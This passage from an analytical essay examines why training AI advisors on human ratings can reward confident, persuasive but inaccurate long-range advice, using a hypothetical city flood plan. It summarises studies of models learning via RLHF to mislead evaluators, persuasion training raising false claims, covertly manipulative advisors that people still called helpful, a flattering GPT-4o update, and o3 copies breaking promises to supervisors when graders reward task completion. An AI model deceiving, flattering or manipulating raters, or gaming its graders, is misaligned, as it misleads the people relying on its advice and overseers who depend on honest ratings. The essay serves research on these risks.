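This is strong evidence that the mechanism can work, but the conditions were unusually favorable to it. The customers had no source of information except the chatbot, and the chatbot faced no penalty for a false claim about a television. Officials can check a proposed wall height against tide records, but not how the marsh will perform in year 15, so on that point they are in much the same position as the customers. Simulating the marsh's future is also far harder than looking up a television's resolution, which limits how much hindsight ratings can improve long-range advice.

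### Simulated raters and real people

A language model playing a customer might be easier to fool than a person. Liang and colleagues tested this on 10 shopping scenarios with 30 people each. The simulated customer preferred the same store as the majority of people in all 10, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. This is reassuring, but with only 10 scenarios, the true rate of agreement on stores could still be as low as 69%.

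They then had 200 people shop with help from two trained chatbots, both based on Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 right after deciding, and again once buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

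People were clearly misled too, but they did not reward the misleading chatbot for it. Their first ratings of the two chatbots differed by 0.05, which is well within chance. Training on these people's feedback would have pushed only weakly, if at all, toward either chatbot. Training on the simulated customers' feedback had produced the misleading one, which suggests that the simulated customers rewarded its claims more than people did.

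The first ratings predicted utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight (p = 0.0005), but not detectably for the other chatbot (p = 0.47). If the test counted each person once, with about 100 people per chatbot, these p-values correspond to correlations of about 0.34 and 0.07, though the second could be positive or negative. As in the illustrative model, how well people's ratings predict outcomes depends on how the developer trained the advisor.

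In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two messages, 20 simulated people chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the more popular one. In the runs below, the model also learned to predict the audience's reasons for choosing. The researchers then used GPT-4o to check messages about new items for misrepresentation or disinformation.

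| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | False or misleading before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou emphasize relative increases, such as 189% more disinformation in Qwen's social media posts. The absolute changes are small, and disinformation fell in Llama's posts. False claims also can't explain most of the gains. Llama's sales pitches won about 6 percentage points more often than an even split, while the share with misrepresentations rose by only 0.3 points. The models presumably learned mostly tone, emphasis and choice of detail, which may or may not mislead anyone.

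The experiment does provide evidence that what persuades a simulated audience also persuades people, at least for short sales pitches. When real people compared the trained Llama model's pitches with the untrained model's, they chose the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. The simulated audience had chosen them 55.9% of the time.

Real users can supply the same incentive, as OpenAI found in 2025 when it trained GPT-4o partly on their clicks and got a flatterer.

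### When raters can check the answer

Training for persuasion should make advice more accurate if true claims are easier to argue for than false ones. The history of one well-known experiment suggests that whether they are easier depends on what the raters can check.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF. In one task, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a long story and argued for it, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. Training raised the approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly changed how many outputs were correct. On items that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted its output more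 often after training, by about 24 percentage points for stories and 18 for programs.

Evaluators' comments suggested how this happened. The trained model invented evidence or cherry-picked it from the stories. Its programs passed simple tests, contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for, and were harder to read.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems with the original study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward model never received the story, so it could not reward correct answers. The model in training received only the opening, which was not enough to work out the answer in about 86% to 89% of cases. When they reran the training, the resulting model gave the same letter almost every time.

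They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy above 70%. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three experimental settings and did not repeat the human evaluations. They accept that optimizing for people's approval creates an incentive to mislead, and dispute only whether this experiment shows this happening under standard training.

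Wen and colleagues replied that cutting texts short is common in training software, and that they deliberately withheld the story from one of the reward models to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. That defence is weak if the experiment is meant to show how ordinary chatbots behave, since a developer would normally give the model the text it is asked about. But the flawed version resembles long-range advice quite closely, because neither officials nor the advisor can look up what the river will do in 2045. Training improved accuracy in the repaired experiment, where the model could find the right answer and the reward model could recognize it. In the original experiment, neither was usually possible, and scores rose because the arguments became more persuasive.

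Evidence from political persuasion also counts against assuming that true claims will persuade people more than false ones. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, checked the factual claims in conversations about UK policy. The number of claims in a conversation predicted how far people's views moved, about equally well for accurate and inaccurate claims. People were also nearly unable to tell when claims were false. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with listeners' sense that the speaker had lied or made things up.

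So the objection holds for only some parts of a flood plan. An engineer on the panel can check a pump's capacity, so training will tend to make the advisor state it correctly. For claims about maintenance in year 15, a well-supported forecast has little advantage in the ratings over one that only sounds well supported.

### How persuasive AI has become

The chatbots in the training experiments were small, but Hackenburg and colleagues tested frontier models against human opponents who had money at stake, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. All the opponents in the table argued about policy issues. The last column shows how many more points AI moved people's agreement than the opponents did, on a 100-point scale.

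| Human persuaders | AI's advantage |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |

Coaching the debaters on the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap, but limiting the AI to replies of human length and speed did. This suggests that the AI's advantage comes from how much information it can deliver. In a separate experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

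Among people the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading does little to correct the ratings, because people give them when the effect is strongest. By the time the officials' enthusiasm has worn off, the training run is over and the city may have signed the contracts.

These systems were instructed to persuade, and participants were paid to keep talking. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a test of AI persuasion in ordinary use, in which 3,160 people received a general-purpose chatbot. For eight weeks, some participants' chatbots covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the topic fitted the conversation. This moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly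 persuasive conversation.

Velez and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to lack of opportunity, since the topic never came up for 40% of the users in the covert group. But even if the covert arguments affected only the other 60%, the effect on them was just 0.057 standard deviations, so passing remarks must also persuade much less than a conversation devoted to the subject.

An advisor writing a flood plan has plenty of opportunity to persuade, because the city has asked it about floods and the panel reads everything it writes. The most relevant result comes from a smaller test in the same study, in which researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave either a balanced view or, without disclosing it, a favourable one. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. A hidden slant can therefore persuade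 reasonably well when it concerns the subject the person came to discuss.

The two studies show that current AI can change what people believe about a policy, which a high foresight value requires. Neither study measured how people rate advice or trained a model on ratings.

### What honesty training can block

Developers also train models to be honest, which could keep the models from raising their ratings through persuasion. In the illustrative model, honesty training increases the effort that persuasion takes, and training on ratings becomes beneficial once persuasion takes more than twice as much effort as soundness. Even imperfect honesty training can reach that threshold.

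Instructions to be truthful seem too weak on their own. El and Zou explicitly instructed their models to stay truthful and grounded in the source, but false claims still became more common in most of their tests. Honesty training could do better, but it most easily catches false statements. A plan can be accurate throughout and still spend ten pages on its strengths and one sentence on its main risk, and it may well win higher ratings than a balanced plan.

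Looking for deception inside a model may not help if none is intended. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It almost perfectly recognized a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger, but it did no better than chance on the model that RLHF had made more convincing. Because the stories were shortened, that model may often have been guessing, in which case its internal activity contained no right answer for a probe to find. An advisor that writes confidently about the 2040s could also be guessing.

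Some training also gives models a reason to pay attention to the grader itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning on capabilities, without safety training. They trained each copy further on thousands of invented documents. One version of the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who want honesty. The other version swapped these preferences. A model that cares only about what its developers want should be more honest after training on the first version than on the second.

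In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and was then given a task it could finish only with that tool. The copy from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The figures for the early copy were 40% and 24%. Deference to the grader also grew on average across 14 coding tests, though the evidence was mixed on some of them. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and company leaders, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little over training.

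These results are weak evidence about any advisor now in use, because the graders were automatic, the tasks were not advice, and the copies lacked the safety training that released models go through. But the results do show that honest behaviour can depend on a belief that honesty earns reward. An advisor with that disposition would be careful about a flood plan's pump capacities, which the panel will check, and much less careful about its forecasts for year 15.

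## Why wrong long-range advice can be rated highly and go uncorrected

An official who can't check a forecast for year 15 has to rate the plan that contains it from the document alone. Some features of a document raise its rating whether or not the plan will work. Mistaken ratings would matter less if results soon exposed them, but the results of a 20-year plan arrive long after developers have trained many more advisors.

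Suppose the flood advisor drafts two plans, Riverwall and Stages. The best forecast anyone could make now would be that Stages prevents $40 million more damage than Riverwall by 2045, but the officials don't have it.

| | Riverwall | Stages |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | "Will prevent 90% of flood damage" | "Will probably prevent 60% to 85%" |
| Detail | Describes a storm in 2041 street by street | Gives ranges for rainfall and cost |
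| Story | The wall attracts investment, which pays for its upkeep | Several paths, depending on how fast the sea rises |
| Timing | Promenade opens in year 2, wall needs rebuilding in year 16 | Buyouts start in year 1, most benefits come after year 8 |
| Promise | "A resilient waterfront" | Maximum water levels at six named gauges in years 5, 10 and 15 |

Good advice can also have any of Riverwall's features. Engineers who know a river well have reason to be confident and can give plenty of detail. But training on ratings can teach an advisor to sound confident and give detail without having that knowledge, which is a case of causal Goodhart.

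### What raters reward when they can't check

*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* reports three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisors, who each estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One advisor's probabilities were reasonably accurate and the other's were too extreme. Students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor in all three. According to a Wake Forest University press release (2001), both advisors were right about the same number of stocks, yet most students thought the overconfident one knew more.

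In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (2011), Radzevick and Moore had people sell advice. Overconfidence helped them sell it, and sellers who competed for customers exaggerated their certainty more than sellers paired with a single customer. In an experiment by Moore that paid volunteers for guessing weights correctly, buyers preferred confident advisors even when those advisors had a poor record, according to a press report reprinted in Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) cite research suggesting that advisors knowingly overstate their confidence because they expect to benefit.

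Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who think reflectively see moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones. This preference disappears when the situation is very certain. The state of a river in 2045 is not, so a panel of reflective officials might rate Stages higher for giving an honest range.

Adding detail to a forecast can make it seem more likely even though the detail makes it less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 245 students about events in the following year. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The others estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because an earthquake is only one of many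 possible causes, but the average estimates were 2.2% for the flood alone and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood. Attendees at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts, made the same mistake. They gave a 0.14% chance to a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and a 0.47% chance to such a suspension together with a Russian invasion of Poland.

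Details have more effect when they form a coherent story. In another of their experiments, 58% of students thought a man was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than simply to have had a heart attack. When the heart attack and the age described two unrelated men, only 29% made the equivalent error. The wording of the question also matters. In a similar problem, 65% of students made the error when estimating percentages, but only 25% did when estimating how many of 100 men fitted each description.

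Riverwall's story comes true only if five things happen: builders finish the wall on time, investors come, tax revenue rises, the council spends it on upkeep, and the wall holds. If each step has an 85% chance given the steps before it, the chance that all five happen is 44%. Officials who find every step plausible may rate the plan as though all five together were about as likely as any one of them.

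The evidence on advice with early benefits and late costs is less direct. In the month-long chatbot trial, mood improved immediately, but there was no lasting benefit. Officials rating Riverwall can easily imagine the promenade, but a future council will have to pay to rebuild the wall.

Vague advice is hard to prove wrong. No flood could clearly refute "a resilient waterfront," for example. Riverwall's 90% figure sounds precise, but it is also hard to check, because nobody will see how much damage the city would have suffered without the wall. Even when a precise forecast fails, experts can make excuses for it, as Tetlock found when he asked experts about political events. Those who had been at least 80% certain were right only 45% of the time, according to Bet On It's *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence*. Experts whose forecasts had failed remained nearly as confident in their understanding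 of politics as those whose forecasts had come true. They often said they had been almost right, while experts who had been right very rarely said they had almost been wrong.

Raters who know about an advisor's incentives can only partly protect themselves. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (2026), Egorov and Sonin model an AI whose objective combines accuracy with how well off its users think they are. It biases its advice toward what each user wants to believe. Sophisticated users can correct for this bias, but they still learn less because the AI's messages vary less with the facts.

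### Advisors that people rated well

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice when an AI advisor is working against them. Each of 233 participants considered three hypothetical decisions, either financial (such as choosing a fitness tracker) or emotional (such as handling a fight with a close friend). Each decision had one best option and three worse ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking with an AI advisor.

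One group of participants got a neutral advisor. A second group's advisor had a hidden instruction to promote one of the worse options, and a third group's advisor had the same instruction plus a list of psychological tactics. *PNAS* published the study in September 2026. A commentary on that version, Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), describes the hidden instruction as a scoring rule that gave the advisor 100 points if the user chose the target option, 50 for another bad option and nothing for the best one.

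In the financial scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in about 60% of cases after talking with either manipulative advisor. The preprint gives two different figures for the neutral advisor, 28% and 36%. In the emotional scenarios, the rates were about 42% for each manipulative advisor and 13% for the neutral one. Most participants still called the manipulative advisors helpful.

| Share who called the advisor helpful | Financial | Emotional |
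|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.5% | 87% |
| Hidden goal | 87% | 86% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 79% | 76% |

A developer who only checked that most users were satisfied would have approved all three advisors. But training on these ratings would not have favoured manipulation, because the neutral advisor scored highest in both domains. The financial percentages correspond to 39 of 40 people for the neutral advisor, 33 of 38 for the one with only a hidden goal, and 30 of 38 for the one with tactics. The gap between the first two could be chance, but the drop to 30 of 38 is probably real.

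The tactics did not reliably increase the harm, but they seem to have made the advisor less popular and may have made its hidden motive easier to spot. In the financial scenarios, 29% of the people who talked with the advisor using tactics mentioned signs of a hidden motive unprompted, compared with 13% for the advisor that had only the hidden goal. Training on such ratings would therefore tend to remove clumsy tactics faster than it would remove the bias. Checking for false statements wouldn't catch much of the bias either, because only 3.9% of the tactical advisor's responses in the financial scenarios used fabricated information, while 30% tried to make the user feel good.

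The decisions were hypothetical, and the researchers instructed the advisors to mislead. Google DeepMind (2026) also prompted AI to manipulate people, in nine studies with more than 10,000 participants. These experiments show what people fail to notice, but not how often ordinary training produces an advisor with such a bias.

Highly rated advice doesn't always influence people. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a real lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some participants first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some didn't discuss it with anyone.

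People found the AI more trustworthy than the human advisors and its advice more convincing, each by about 0.9 standard deviations. With a gap that large, a randomly chosen AI advisor would be rated higher than a randomly chosen human about 74% of the time. But average donations were £25.80 with AI advice, £28.30 with human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance. The data don't rule out that AI advice lowered donations by as much as £10 compared with no advice.

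The ratings can't have reflected better recommendations about how much to give, since AI and human advisors suggested almost the same amount on average, £36.70 and £35.90 respectively. The AI wrote about eight times as many words, gave reasons more often, and affirmed what the person planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for humans. When the researchers put the donation question to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, but in conversation it accommodated the user. People who saw their advisor as more agreeable also tended to see it as less manipulative, whether the advisor was human or AI.

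The experiment shows that ratings can differ greatly when recommendations and decisions hardly differ. It doesn't measure ρ, because nobody can say which donation was correct. The result is partly reassuring, since bad advice does no harm if nobody acts on it. But these participants mostly knew what they wanted, and their initial preferences explained about two thirds of the variation in their final decisions. By contrast, a city that commissions flood plans may well build the one its officials rate highest, and in the well-being trial about three quarters of people said they had followed the AI's personal advice.

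### Why the error isn't corrected in time

A diner finds out within a day that a restaurant tip was bad, and a developer can collect thousands of such results in a week. But if the developer releases a new flood advisor every six months, it will release 40 versions before a 20-year plan from the first one ends.

An error can spread to almost all plans long before then. In the earlier example, one round of training raised the share of plans with an exact cost figure from 20% to 65%. If the next generation starts from that advisor and the reward model still scores exact figures higher by the same amount, the share rises to 93%, and to 99% in the generation after that. The whole change takes 18 months. Officials may tire of exact figures once nearly every plan has them, but by then the advisor will rarely give them a plan without one for comparison.

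The result will be hard to interpret in 2045. Flood damage depends on which storms came, whether later councils maintained the wall and what towns upstream built. Suppose these influences give the damage prevented a standard deviation of $100 million. If one city built Riverwall and an otherwise identical city built Stages, Stages would do better only 61% of the time, despite its expected advantage of $40 million. Researchers would need about 100 cities following each plan to have an 80% chance of detecting that advantage.

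A single result can even favour the worse forecaster. Suppose two advisors are each right 70% of the time, but one claims to be 70% sure and the other 95% sure. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. Over many forecasts, the 70% advisor averages 0.21 and the 95% advisor 0.27. But after just one forecast, the 95% advisor has the better score 70% of the time, because it scores better whenever both are right. The 70% advisor needs about 40 forecasts to have a 95% chance of being ahead.

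The error can also spread to other advisors. Expert ratings are expensive, so developers have reason to reuse each other's ratings and reward models. *Alignment Tampering* points out that a pairwise comparison records which answer a person preferred, but not why. If Riverwall is both better written and more confident than Stages, the comparison doesn't show which quality led the officials to choose it. A reward model trained on many such choices may reward confidence as well as good writing, and every advisor trained on that reward model may learn to sound confident. A city that consults five advisors and gets five versions of Riverwall could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation, even though all five learned from the same panel's ratings.

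Cities' choice of advisor can have the same effect even if developers share nothing. A city looking for an advisor will ask other cities about theirs, and most of those cities will be only a few years into their plans. A developer whose advisor is frank about year 15 may lose contracts now and be out of business by the 2040s, when its forecasts might prove right. Some errors will surface sooner, for example if a storm overtops the wall in year three. Errors are most likely to last when raters share them and early results don't reveal them.

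### Whether easily measured goals win out

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a similar problem across a whole society. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as persuading someone to vote for a candidate, but it doesn't work for helping that person decide whether their vote would lead to the kind of society they want. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it widens the gap between how well people can pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. Investors, for example, might end up "surrounded by advisors who manipulate them into thinking they've had an impact."

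Christiano expects people to notice such problems at first and to fix them with better measures. But as the systems grow more complex, choosing better measures becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning. People then choose measures by trial and error too, and judge the fixes by whatever is easy to measure. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. He presented this as the most likely form of failure, and later said he thought people would more likely than not solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

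Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected that new technologies usually do much more good than harm, and that even a search engine optimized for simple metrics gives people far better access to information than they had before. He also argued that institutions resist being optimized. Politicians are slow to pursue even simple measures such as GDP, and governments already regulate finance and health care heavily to prevent much smaller harms than Christiano describes.

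Ngo's main objection is that AI systems could learn a general motivation to follow instructions, which has no particular bias toward measurable goals, and carry it over from short tasks to long ones. Developers can't run many training episodes that each last years, so they will train on a wide range of short tasks and rely on this kind of carryover. Society can also put far more work into evaluating a finished system than into each training example, perhaps with thousands of specialists working for years. A system that never trained on those evaluations would have had no practice at gaming them.

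Christiano replied that training could just as naturally teach a system to "do what the instruction-giver would rate highly" as to "follow instructions", and that the former earns more reward wherever the two differ. He added that developers would keep choosing systems that did well on the expensive evaluations, which would then become targets themselves. He put the chance of AI systems learning something like helpfulness, if people really try, between 25% and 75%. During the exchange, Ngo became more sympathetic to the argument and no longer fully endorsed the original objections, which were partly based on a misreading of it.

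The evidence since then doesn't settle what AI systems learn. The late-stage copies of o3 deferred more to the grader, as Christiano feared, but they had no safety training. Today's advisors follow vague instructions about unfamiliar problems, as Ngo expected. When the panel can't check an advisor's claims, its ratings won't show whether the advisor wants to help or wants high ratings.

Ngo's point about institutions holds up well when people can see the failure. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update after three days, but users could recognize the flattery in a single conversation. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, most of the people who were misled called their advisor helpful. Expensive evaluation would also help a city. A team of engineers with a year to study Riverwall could well find the cost of rebuilding the wall in year 16. But they would still be rating the advice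 before seeing its results, and they could make some of the same errors as the panel.

Christiano's argument is weakest on competition. He later explained that organizations pursuing easily measured goals tend to succeed and so gain control of more resources. Ngo answered that this holds only where success depends on people who watch the metrics, since an organization that neglects everything else eventually suffers for it. A restaurant guide that recommends bad restaurants will lose its readers within months, but a company selling bad flood plans could prosper for 15 years before the first of its walls needs rebuilding.

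## What better raters and longer deliberation can add

If results arrive too late to correct bad advice, the ratings have to improve. The flood city could put more officials on the panel, choose more skilled ones, train them or give them longer to think. Each of these changes can reduce rater error but not luck, and they differ in how well they remove the errors that an advisor learns to exploit.

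### What averaging removes

The earlier formula for averaging raters follows from adding up their scores. Suppose m officials score every plan, and put each official's scores, and the outcomes, on a scale with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each official's scores have a correlation of ρ with outcomes and of r with any other official's scores. The sum of the m scores then has a covariance of mρ with outcomes. Its variance is m, from the officials' own variances, plus m(m − 1)r, from the covariances between them. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation gives the correlation between the panel's total and the outcome:

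mρ / √(m + m(m − 1)r) = ρ√m / √(1 + (m − 1)r)

The average has the same correlation as the total. With ρ = 0.2 and r = 0.3, the correlation is 0.27 for three officials, 0.33 for ten and 0.35 for thirty. Adding more officials cannot raise it above ρ/√r, which is 0.37 here.

The limit exists because averaging cancels only what differs between officials. With r = 0.3, what the officials have in common accounts for 30% of the variance in one official's scores and 81% of the variance in the average of ten. The common part includes both sound knowledge, such as how high the river rose last time, and shared mistakes. If it were all knowledge, 0.37 would be the best anyone could do and the rest would be luck. But if the officials are all too easily impressed by exact cost figures, a forecaster who isn't could do better.

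Training exploits the mistakes that raters share, because the reward model already averages out their personal quirks. If every official has the same weakness, expanding the panel from ten to 100 doesn't reduce it.

A city may therefore do better to recruit different kinds of raters than more of the same kind. If a mixture of hydrologists, insurers and maintenance crews lowered r to 0.15 and each rater still had a ρ of 0.2, the average of ten ratings would have a correlation of 0.41 with the outcome.

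### The ceiling set by luck

If the best possible forecast explains a share q of the variance in outcomes, a perfect rater's ratings correlate with outcomes at ρ = √q. When 10% of the variance is forecastable, this maximum is about 0.32, so an official with a ρ of 0.2 already achieves about 63% of it.

The ceiling also limits how much officials can disagree. No average of their ratings can predict outcomes better than the best possible forecast, so ρ/√r can't exceed √q, and r must be at least ρ²/q. If 10% of the variance is forecastable and ρ = 0.2, r must be at least 0.4. The panel with r = 0.3 could exist only if at least 13% of the variance were forecastable.

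Nobody knows the value of q for a 20-year flood plan, and it is hard to estimate even for events a few months away. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) analysed forecasts from the Good Judgment Project and concluded that no one knows how much more accurate such forecasts could become. One question in September 2011 was whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly how often such confrontations happen in a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored worse on this question than untrained people working alone, probably because the teams had sensibly lowered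 their estimates further.

Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* predicts that AI forecasters will soon show how accurate forecasts can get. If their accuracy levels off near that of the best human forecasters, those humans were already close to the limit.

Economic statistics give some idea of what can be predicted decades ahead. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2026) tests six simple statistical models on ten variables, such as growth, inflation and interest rates. The 2024 version of the paper describes 136 series, each covering roughly 150 years in one country. At each point in the past, a model used only earlier data to produce a range that should contain the average of the next 10, 25 or 50 years 68% of the time.

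The table shows how often the ranges did contain it, for one of the better models in each group. The first number is the median across series, and the brackets show the span of the middle half of the series.

| | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, inflation and similar series (autoregressive model) | 70% (61–80) | 66% (53–78) | 54% (28–80) |
| Interest rates and similar series (random walk) | 70% (58–77) | 72% (39–84) | 78% (44–89) |

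Lunsford and West judge these models reasonably well calibrated at 10 and 25 years but find none well calibrated at 50. They have very little evidence at 50 years, because they use the first 48 years of each series to fit the first model, which leaves at most two 50-year forecasts that don't overlap. Even at 25 years there are only four.

Good calibration at 25 years is weak evidence about ρ, because a model can be calibrated just by giving wide ranges. NBER's *Evaluating Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, a summary of an earlier version of the research, gives a projection of 1% for long-term interest rates, with a range from −1.7% to 3.7%. On a score that penalizes both wide ranges and misses, the autoregressive model's 25-year ranges for growth and similar series did about as well as those of a model that always predicts the past average. An official could be perfectly calibrated by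 giving every flood plan the same suitably wide forecast, but that forecast wouldn't help anyone choose between the plans.

### Whether a good record identifies good raters

Some people forecast reliably better than others over short horizons. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) studied 743 people who forecast political and economic events for two years. After the first 25 questions closed, the researchers identified the 100 most and 100 least accurate forecasters. On the remaining questions, the two groups still differed by more than half a standard deviation on average. A city could also use short-term questions to find good forecasters, but it would want to know whether their skill extends to the 2040s.

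In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered 169 people to forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some questions covered the next few years and others the rest of the century. About half the participants were experts on these subjects, and the others were superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

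Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be chance. Superforecasters and experts both easily beat educated members of the public. But according to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules: assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat extending the trend either.

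The two groups also made some of the same mistakes. They underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology.

| | Superforecasters | Experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% chance | 8.6% chance | Happened |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
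| Carbon dioxide captured directly from air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

Any average of the two groups' hydrogen forecasts is still at least $3 too low. A city could make the same sort of error if it asked both kinds of forecaster about pump costs and trusted their answers because they agreed.

The correlations between people's short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risk were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were as divided as everyone else about the risks by 2100. If they had mostly agreed, that would have been some reason to adopt their view.

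This finding is weaker than it may seem, because it compares short-run accuracy with long-run opinions, and nobody can yet score the long-run forecasts. Short-run skill might carry over to long-run forecasts even if accurate people disagree about a hard question. The participants had also passed a selection process, so they differed less in skill than a random group would, and 38 questions don't measure those differences precisely. For now, a record on questions about the next three years gives a city very little basis for choosing between two officials who disagree about year 15. Credentials may not help much either, since DellaVigna and Vivalt found that expertise made no difference to accuracy even for ordinary policy trials.

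### Training, teams and time to think

The best evidence that raters can improve comes from experiments inside the Good Judgment Project. In the first year, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned 1,593 forecasters to different kinds of training and different ways of working. The more effective training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events happen, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Some forecasters worked alone, while others shared news and criticized each other's reasoning in online teams. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average.

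A third group worked alone but could see how everyone else's forecasts were distributed. This resembles the Delphi method, in which experts revise anonymous estimates after seeing a summary of the group's answers. These forecasters did better than people who saw no one else's forecasts but worse than teams, so the discussion itself seems to have helped.

The table shows Brier scores from the second year. Each is the sum of the squared errors for every possible answer, so scores range from 0 to 2, and answering 50% to a yes-or-no question always scores 0.5.

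| | First week of a question | Last week |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Elite teams | 0.25 | 0.07 |

The researchers formed the elite teams from the most accurate 2% of first-year forecasters. These teams also revised their forecasts more often, making 7.8 per question compared with 1.6 in regular teams. For both reasons, their lead doesn't show what teamwork does for ordinary people.

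The first-week scores are more relevant to advice, since a panel scores a flood plan at the start and can't revise its scores later. At that stage, training cut the error of people working alone by 9%, and teamwork cut it by 17%. But waiting helped more than either. Untrained people working alone in the last week, when the event was a few months closer, did about as well as the elite teams had done in the first.

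Mellers, Stone and colleagues express the effects as correlations with forecasting error. The correlation was −0.17 for training and −0.30 for teamwork, so both were associated with smaller errors. The strongest correlation, −0.49, was for how often people updated their forecasts. It disappeared when the researchers looked only at first forecasts, but the other effects remained.

The benefits of training seem to last. *Developing expert political judgment*, a 2016 study of all four years of the project, found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%.

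It is tempting to assume that an hour of training would do the same for officials rating a 20-year plan. Luck makes that impossible if there is enough of it. For well-calibrated forecasts,

average squared error = variance of outcomes × (1 − ρ²)

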